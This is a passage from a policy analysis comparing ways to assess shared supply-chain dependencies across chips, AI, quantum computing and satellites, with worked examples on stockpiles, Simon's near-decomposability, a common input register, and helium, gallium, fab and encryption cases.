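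An analyst could take the lower of each country's two scores instead. Country A would keep its 60 and Country B would get 31.4. This is the fixed recipe of the simplest input-output models, and it has the same fault of allowing no adjustment. Country B can import chips in normal times, as the United States does. A geometric mean, which the United Nations has used in its Human Development Index since 2010, gives a result between these extremes:

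Country B: 100^(25/60) × 31.4^(35/60) ≈ 51

Country A still scores 60. No formula can determine which result is right, because that depends on who sells chips to Country B and whether those suppliers would keep selling in a crisis. An analyst would need to know about the links between countries as well as each country's strength.

The AI score has a similar gap. It combines measures such as private funding, publications, notable models and internet use, and gauges computing power by counting a country's ranked supercomputers. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this count misses much of the computing used for AI, for which they lacked comparable national data. A supercomputer also counts the same whether its chips come from a domestic factory or from Taiwan. Most of the data are from 2023, before much of the recent growth in AI data centres.

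The researchers acknowledge these dependencies, writing that no country controls the whole supply chain for advanced chips and that progress in one sector can speed up others. Their online dashboard lets users change the weights, but different weights would still allow a high AI score to compensate for a lack of chips.

### A scorecard without a total

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research organisation, compares only the United States and China, one technology at a time, and does not combine the results into a single total. Its analysts score each country from 1 to 5 in five categories: innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and government policy. They choose different measures for each technology and give more weight to those they consider more informative. They also judge whether each measure is moving in favour of China or the United States.

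A country with excellent laboratories but no factories would score high on innovation and low on industrial capacity. Separate scores show this weakness, which an overall average would hide. The industrial capacity category also includes control of critical inputs, so a good analyst would examine chip supplies when scoring AI.

SCSP plans to compare its results across technologies, mainly to find common trends. If the United States trailed China in industrial capacity for several technologies, for example, SCSP would recommend national attention to manufacturing. That advice could be valuable, but it would not show whether those technologies rely on the same plant. Two technologies could each score 4 out of 5 for industrial capacity, yet production of both could stop if a shared supplier failed.

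### Which groupings examine the links?

AMD's Versal FPGAs are a practical test of these groupings because they can be used in both quantum controllers and satellites and are made on the same TSMC production lines.

| Grouping | Main purpose | Would it reveal the shared chip? |
|---|---|---|
| EU technology assessments | Prevent leakage of know-how | Not yet, because space is unfinished |
| EU high-risk areas, 2025 | Choose policies for each type of danger | Possibly, if officials know where the chip goes |
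| White House list, 2026 | Guide research and maintain leadership | No |
| Assessments planned in the 2026 US strategy | Find single points of failure | Yes, if they cover several technologies |
| Outbound investment rules | Keep capital from China's military technology | No |
| September 2024 export controls | Restrict sensitive exports | Only if officials wanted to restrict it |
| Pentagon priorities | Deliver equipment within three years | Perhaps, if one office manages both uses |
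| China's five-year plan | Replace foreign suppliers | Perhaps, as an import to replace |
| Harvard index | Compare national strength | No |
| SCSP scorecard | Compare the United States and China | No |

The EU's work since December 2025 and the assessments planned in the American strategy come closest to examining links between technologies. In both, officials are to look for a weakness that could affect several sectors, but neither has yet produced a public study that traces one input through chips, AI, quantum computers and satellites. Export controls and China's plan cover supply chains in detail, but for narrower purposes. The White House list, the investment rules and both institutes' rankings mostly treat technologies separately.

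## When is it better to assess them together, and when separately?

Most official lists of critical technologies don't identify the inputs those technologies share. Some researchers therefore want governments to routinely assess technologies together. Others expect joint studies to be too vague to act on and would rather have specialists examine one supply chain at a time. The better choice can differ from one input to the next, even within a single technology.

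### The case for assessing them together

*Securing America's Future* (2023), by the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), proposes a single American office to study critical technologies. It argues that these technologies depend on one another and that the resulting problems cross departmental boundaries. Semiconductors, for instance, concern the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy. The National Science Foundation funded the NNCTA for a pilot year, and most of its members were university researchers.

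Under the proposal, a programme manager with technical expertise would run the work on each topic for a limited term, as at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A technical director would look for links between topics, and a government director would look for problems that concern several departments. They and the head of the programme would decide which topics to fund and which to drop, a decision that someone working on only one topic could hardly make well.

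For the pilot's study of car batteries, NNCTA paired two researchers who had never worked together. They combined models of mineral supply with models of the car market and simulated cuts in lithium and cobalt supply in 2030. Such cuts could leave nearly a million American households unable to buy a new vehicle and cost consumers about $24 billion. Prices would rise for conventional cars as well as electric ones, which a study of batteries alone would probably not have shown.

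This result supports combining disciplines more than combining technologies. The pilot studied AI and semiconductors separately, and its main findings on them concerned jobs, training and research, not inputs that both need. Its members also have a stake in the proposal, because the new office would pay for research like theirs.

Rodríguez recommends making convergence a mandatory part of the EU's impact assessments, the studies that the Commission prepares before it proposes major laws. The main reason is to avoid missing opportunities. EU funding calls can be so narrow that quantum software engineers who work on AI, for example, struggle to get money. Rodríguez also warns that Europe could become locked in to foreign platforms if officials ignore how technologies combine.

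A table in Rodríguez's paper lists how eight digital technologies enable or depend on one another, and all 56 spaces for links between different technologies are filled. For instance, chipmakers provide radiation-hardened parts for spacecraft, and AI interprets satellite images. A satellite can take pictures without AI, although it cannot work without its chips. The table is a good source of ideas for new products, but an official who used it to decide which technologies to assess together would end up assessing all eight together.

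### A reserve that three separate reviews reject

The financial argument for joint assessment is easier to see in a made-up case. Suppose that a stockpile of some material would cost $10 million and be worth $4 million to each of three sectors: chipmaking, quantum computing and satellites. Reviewers who considered only one sector would reject it:

4 − 10 = −6

Reviewers who considered all three would accept it:

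(3 × 4) − 10 = 2

If the sectors split the cost equally, each would pay about $3.3 million for something worth $4 million. The separate reviews are not mistaken, since no single sector should pay the whole cost. Someone with a budget that covers all three sectors has to add up the benefits. But the net gain is only $2 million, so the joint review is not worth doing if it adds more than that to the cost of the separate reviews.

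The calculation also assumes that one stockpile can serve everybody. If it holds enough for only one sector and a single event leaves all three short, it may be worth only $4 million in that emergency. Suppose that each sector has a 5% chance of a shortage in a given year. If the shortages have separate causes, two or more sectors will need the stockpile in the same year only about 0.7% of the time:

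3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If the shortages have one cause, all three will need the reserve at once 5% of the time. A common cause therefore makes joint assessment more important but a small shared reserve less useful. Analysts need to know why shortages happen before they can decide how large the reserve should be.

Some remedies avoid this problem because one user doesn't reduce what is available to the next. Examples include a published encryption standard and a successful test of a substitute material. Analysts can correctly add up the benefits of these remedies even if every sector needs them on the same day.

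Separate reviews can also lead to overspending. If the stockpile were worth $12 million to each sector, reviewers working separately would approve three stockpiles, costing $30 million in total, even though one might have been enough if the shortages rarely coincided.

### The case for keeping the studies separate

In *An Economic Security Doctrine For Europe*, Wolf (2025) of the German think tank cep recommends that the EU monitor risks by value chain, the series of steps from raw materials to a finished product. Wolf compared six technology fields using data on trade, production and patents. EU imports of AI-related goods were at times more than twice domestic production, while dependence on imported advanced materials stayed low. China supplied almost 40% of EU imports of energy technology, a much higher share than in the other fields.

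Import risks and research risks did not consistently occur together either. EU fields with few import sources tended to have a wider spread of foreign research partners, while such fields in Japan tended to have few research partners. Wolf therefore advises against calculating one overall "criticality score". A field with risky imports and secure research partnerships could get the same score as a field with moderate risks in both, but only the first urgently needs new suppliers.

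Technologies also differ in how much there is to measure. Wolf left out quantum technology and space because the available product and patent codes did not separate them well enough. The same measures would therefore have given an analyst figures for AI and chips, but not for quantum computing or satellites. NNCTA found that the best method depends partly on how widely people have adopted a technology. Trade statistics may be adequate for memory chips, which companies sell by the million, but an analyst of quantum refrigerators will learn more by talking to the few firms that make them.

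Specialists matter for the same reason. A panel of twelve could consist entirely of people who build quantum computers, like those CNAS interviewed, or include three specialists from each of the four technologies. The mixed panel would be more likely to notice an input that several of the technologies share, but less likely to know that a pulse-tube cooler needs holmium.

Broad categories can also lead governments to the wrong remedy. Brackett warns that defining the AI supply chain too broadly makes it harder to set priorities, while defining it too narrowly misses risks. Specialised chips such as FPGAs have different weaknesses from leading-edge GPUs, though American chip policy has assumed they are the same. China is strong in the later stages of FPGA production, a problem that another leading-edge fab would not solve, so Brackett recommends support for assembly, testing and packaging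 plants in allied countries.

The factory that TSMC is building in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP is another example. Rodríguez expects it to benefit European AI, supercomputing and 6G networks. But TSMC plans to use manufacturing processes of 12 nanometres and older there, which mainly suit cars and industrial equipment. The factory cannot make the logic chips for today's leading AI accelerators, although "semiconductors" covers both kinds of chip.

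Even so, Wolf accepts that studying one value chain at a time misses competition for shared materials. For instance, makers of electric cars and wind turbines both buy permanent magnets. Wolf suggests tracing such effects with general equilibrium models, which calculate how prices and purchases adjust across many markets at once. These models need data on each material, but much of that data is missing for gases and specialised chips.

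Separate studies can easily overlap without anyone noticing. In Wolf's categories, the product codes for optical-fibre cable appear under both semiconductors and connectivity, and those for solid-state storage appear under both AI and connectivity. Two teams could each report the same imports as a risk in their own field, and an official who added their figures would count those imports twice.

### When can analysts safely study one part alone?

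In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" if the links within its parts are strong and the links between those parts are weak but not zero.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, but only thin partitions separate the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences even out within hours inside each room but take days to even out across the building.

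To put numbers on this, suppose that the temperature gap between two cubicles in one room halves every hour, while the gap between two rooms halves every 100 hours:

remaining gap = starting gap × (½)^(hours passed ÷ halving time)

After five hours, the temperature gap between cubicles has shrunk to 3% of its original size, while the gap between rooms is still at 97%. Someone studying one room over an afternoon can therefore ignore the rest of the building. Over a week, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer in each room is enough.

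*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) works out the mathematics of nearly decomposable systems. It describes a system as a square table of numbers that gives the strength of every link. In a nearly decomposable system, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, one for each part, and all the others are close to zero. Analysts can then do a separate calculation for each part and one simple calculation that represents each part by a single number.

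This division suits helium fairly well. An analyst studying quantum computing needs to know the price of helium and how much is available, but not how a fab cools its wafers. Quantum laboratories use so little helium that the analyst can treat the price as given. That assumption is less safe for an analyst studying chips, because chipmakers buy about a quarter of the world's helium and their own bids raise the price.

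Analysts who apply Simon's idea to supply chains also need to be careful about how they measure a link's strength. Simon points out that a table of what industries buy from one another looks nearly decomposable, with most purchases concentrated among a few closely related industries. In such a table, helium would look like a very weak link to chipmaking because it costs so little. Analysts should therefore judge a link by what happens when it breaks rather than by how much money is normally spent on it.

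Simon also mentions an exception. Households buy from most industries, so the part of the economy that represents their consumption is strongly linked to nearly all the others and needs special treatment. Encryption is similar, because all four technologies use the same few encryption methods. An input like this probably deserves its own study. The team would need to understand encryption thoroughly and know how each technology uses it, but would not have to study every other aspect of chips, AI, quantum computers and satellites.

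The links can also change. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post, argues that Simon's account is significantly incomplete because it leaves out the theory of complex adaptive systems, in which members respond to one another and change how the whole system behaves. Governments respond to one another in this way. In December 2024, China reacted to American rules on AI memory by banning gallium exports to the United States within a day. The ban could have made it wrong to study the two supply chains separately, even if that had been reasonable a month earlier.

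### How well can experts foresee combined effects?

A joint assessment can map the inputs that technologies share today and predict how the technologies will combine in future. A British study suggests that prediction is much harder. For *Securing converged technologies*, Dwyer and Brough (2025) asked 20 experts how converging technologies would affect cyber security. They interviewed 16 of them for about an hour each in January and February 2025 and held a three-hour workshop with the other four. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology paid for the work.

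The experts felt most comfortable discussing one technology at a time. Some named pairs, nine in all, and the most common was AI with quantum technology. Nobody named a group of three or more. None of the experts suggested a type of technology outside the categories NATO already uses, so advisers may overlook technologies that their government's list leaves out.

Participants disagreed about how far anyone can foresee the effects. Some thought they might be easier to predict in defence, where analysts can model a technology's development more rigorously, while others thought harms in everyday life might be easier to predict. They also disagreed about whether past developments could have been foreseen. One computer scientist did not believe that security experts could have foreseen ChatGPT. Six participants mentioned the smartphone, which combined computing, mobile networks and new kinds of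 business, and changed security in ways that would have been hard to manage in advance.

Several participants blamed divisions within government. One said "we shoot ourselves in the foot by considering emerging technologies individually". But another said talk of convergence could be "empty words" that come and go with policy fashions. Dwyer and Brough recommend a long-term task force drawn from universities, industry and government, and suggest that it focus on technologies that are nearly ready for use.

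The paper describes the study's limits. The researchers recruited all but one of the participants through their own contacts, and most of the participants worked in cyber security. Twenty people cannot represent experts in general, and specialists in satellites or chip manufacturing might have named different combinations. The interviews also covered a great deal in an hour. Even so, the results are a reason not to simply put experts from different fields in a room and ask what might go wrong.

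None of the nine pairs explicitly joined AI with encryption. Less than two years later, AI models had found weaknesses in encryption already in use. Even without predicting this, a government could have recorded in 2025 that all four technologies relied on the same encryption methods, and planned for those methods to fail for any reason.

### Separate studies with a common register

A government can keep specialist studies and still look for links between them. NNCTA proposes a similar arrangement, in which programme managers would specialise and a technical director would look across their work. The director would need a practical way to find overlaps, and a common register of inputs could provide one.

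Each team would list the inputs its technology cannot do without. For each input, it would record in a shared register the exact specification, the supplier and factory, how many days stocks would last, how long switching to a substitute would take, and who could stop the supply. An official could then search the register for entries that appear in more than one study.

This is much less work than asking every team to compare notes with every other team. The number of possible pairs among n studies is:

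n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Comparing four studies two at a time means checking six pairs, which is manageable, but the EU's ten technology areas would require 45. With a register, ten teams would each submit one list. The quantum computing and satellite teams could both list AMD's 7-nanometre Versal FPGA, and a search would find the match even if the two teams never met.

The register would work only if everyone used the same names. One team might write "helium", another "rare gases" and a third "industrial gases". It would also need a rule about how far up the supply chain to look, because a chip team that stopped at TSMC would not record the helium TSMC buys. A reasonable rule might be to follow each critical supplier at least one step further, and to continue wherever only one or two sources remain.

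Getting the information would be harder than organising it. NNCTA says the United States lacks adequate data on global production, and recommends partnerships with companies to collect more. Wolf wants governments to make better use of public data before they impose new reporting requirements. A government could start with the 20 inputs that each of the four technology teams considers most worrying. That would be at most 80 entries, few enough for officials to check by hand.

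The register would also be valuable to an attacker because it would effectively list the country's weakest points. Only a few officials should see all of it, and each team could receive just the entries that match its own. Some links would never appear in the register, such as AI's ability to find flaws in encryption, because they aren't supplies that anyone buys.

### Four tests for a shared input

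Most matches in the register would not deserve a joint study. All four technologies use steel and electricity, for example, but so does nearly everything else. Four questions can help officials decide which matches to pursue:

1. Do the technologies need the same input at the same grade? A broad label such as "semiconductors" can hide differences that prevent one product from replacing another.
2. Could one event or one actor cut off all of them? If not, the failures are probably independent, and separate studies will describe them well enough.
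3. Would one remedy serve all of them? The three sectors in the stockpile example gained from a joint review only because they could use the same reserve.
4. Do the time horizons match? A sector that needs help within weeks and one that can wait ten years will rarely benefit from the same plan.

The first two questions test whether the sectors share a vulnerability, and the other two test whether they should plan their response together. If an input passes the first pair but not the second, officials should study the danger jointly and leave the remedies to each sector.

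| Test | Helium | Gallium | Leading-edge fabs | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same input and grade? | Mostly | Partly | No | Yes, for public-key methods |
| One event or actor? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Taiwan | Yes |
| One remedy? | Largely | Partly | No | Only the standards |
| Matching horizons? | Roughly | Yes, for the main users | No | No |
| Best approach | Joint study | Small joint study without AI processors | Separate studies and one shared scenario | Joint study of the threat, separate replacement plans |

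### Helium

Fabs, rockets and quantum refrigerators all use ordinary helium, although fabs need it to be extremely pure. Chipmakers kept operating after the Ras Laffan plant closed, so other suppliers evidently could provide gas of the required purity, even though Tom's Hardware described the plant in March 2026 as one of only two that could produce semiconductor-grade helium. Helium-3 should have its own entry in the register because a reserve of ordinary helium would not replace it.

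A joint study is especially useful for a case like the 2026 shortage, because separate studies can each be right and still miss the main effect. A study of chipmaking would correctly rate the risk as fairly low, since chip companies can outbid most other buyers. A study of quantum laboratories might also rate it as low if the analysts assumed that laboratories could keep buying at the usual price. Only an analyst who considered both would ask whether laboratories could still buy at that price once chipmakers started bidding.

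A shared remedy is realistic because the world has plenty of helium underground. According to Fortune (2026), the USGS estimates that the United States has 8.5 billion cubic metres of recoverable helium and the rest of the world 31.3 billion. Together, these would last about 210 years at the 2025 rate of production. Buyers need protection against the sudden loss of a plant or shipping route. A reserve can cover such a loss for several months while suppliers adjust.

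The sectors' time horizons are close enough for joint planning. In March, Fortune quoted a forecast that the shortage would be worst at the start, while suppliers repositioned their containers. Spot prices were still higher in October than in the spring, so the adjustment took longer than the forecast suggested. Fabs, launch companies and laboratories would all have benefited from extra gas during those months, although a sealed quantum refrigerator can go longer without a new supply than a fab can.

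The location of the reserve would matter. Petroni and Orru report that only Texas, Germany and Russia have large underground caverns for storing helium. A study that included Asian chipmakers and small laboratories might recommend more storage containers in Asia, equipment to recycle helium, and a rule that sets aside part of the supply for users who cannot outbid a chipmaker.

### Gallium

Makers of satellite amplifiers, radars and some lasers need gallium, but they buy it in different forms. One company may start with refined metal, while another imports finished wafers of gallium nitride or gallium arsenide. A study of "AI, quantum and space" that treated all three as equally dependent on gallium would exaggerate the risk to AI, because AI processors contain practically none.

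China can restrict all these users at once or only some of them. For example, its licensing officials could approve shipments for phone chargers and refuse them for military radar. A joint study should therefore consider partial bans as well as complete ones.

A stockpile of metal would help any company that can turn it into wafers, but not one that relies on foreign wafers. It would at least be cheap. Two years of American consumption at the mid-2025 European price would cost:

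2 × 19,000 kg × $700 = $26.6 million

This is so little compared with the cost of military radars and satellites that a government should not spend years studying the decision. It could buy the metal now and run a small joint study to find out which companies need wafers instead of metal. The main users plan over similar periods, since satellite and radar programmes last many years and a new refinery takes several years to build. Indium phosphide, which matters more to AI data centres, should have a separate entry.

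### Leading-edge fabs

Leading-edge fabs do not meet the first test, because AI accelerators are made on different production lines from the FPGAs and amplifiers that satellite builders and quantum companies buy.

A blockade of Taiwan is different, because it would stop deliveries from both the newest and the older production lines. Officials should therefore assess the technologies together for that scenario, even if they otherwise study them separately. The assessment would cover the shipping routes and electricity supply that TSMC's factories share, and the order in which the company could restart its lines.

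The remedies would still differ. TSMC's second fab in Arizona will help AI companies but won't replace a 7-nanometre FPGA. A quantum company could instead buy several years' supply in advance. If it needed 500 FPGAs a year at $10,000 each, a three-year reserve would cost $15 million. An AI company cannot do the same, because a year's supply of accelerators could cost many billions of dollars and would sit idle while customers waited for computing power.

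The schedules differ just as much. AI developers want each new generation of chips as soon as it arrives, while a satellite builder may spend years testing one chip and then expect to buy the same model for a decade. A single plan for "advanced chips" would probably follow the AI schedule, because AI companies spend far more. The manufacturer might then stop making an older chip before satellite builders had tested a replacement.

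### Encryption

Encryption passes the first two tests more clearly than any material does, because one mathematical discovery could weaken the public-key methods that all four technologies use. A joint team could assess how serious a new attack is, whereas three separate teams would have to hire from the same small group of cryptographers to answer the same question.

They can also share part of the remedy. NIST's standards are available to everyone, and a satellite operator's use of ML-KEM doesn't limit a data centre's. The same applies to well-checked software and the results of testing a new method. If such a test cost $10 million and were worth $4 million to each of three sectors, the case for paying for it jointly would be stronger than for the stockpile, because an emergency couldn't use up the test's results.

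Installing the new methods is a separate job in each sector. A web company can update its servers, while chipmakers must work with permanent keys and satellite operators with slow radio links. These teams would learn little from planning every step together.

Browsers and satellites also need different deadlines. A browser maker could still change its signature checks with an update in 2030, whereas a satellite buyer may have to choose a signature method years before launch.
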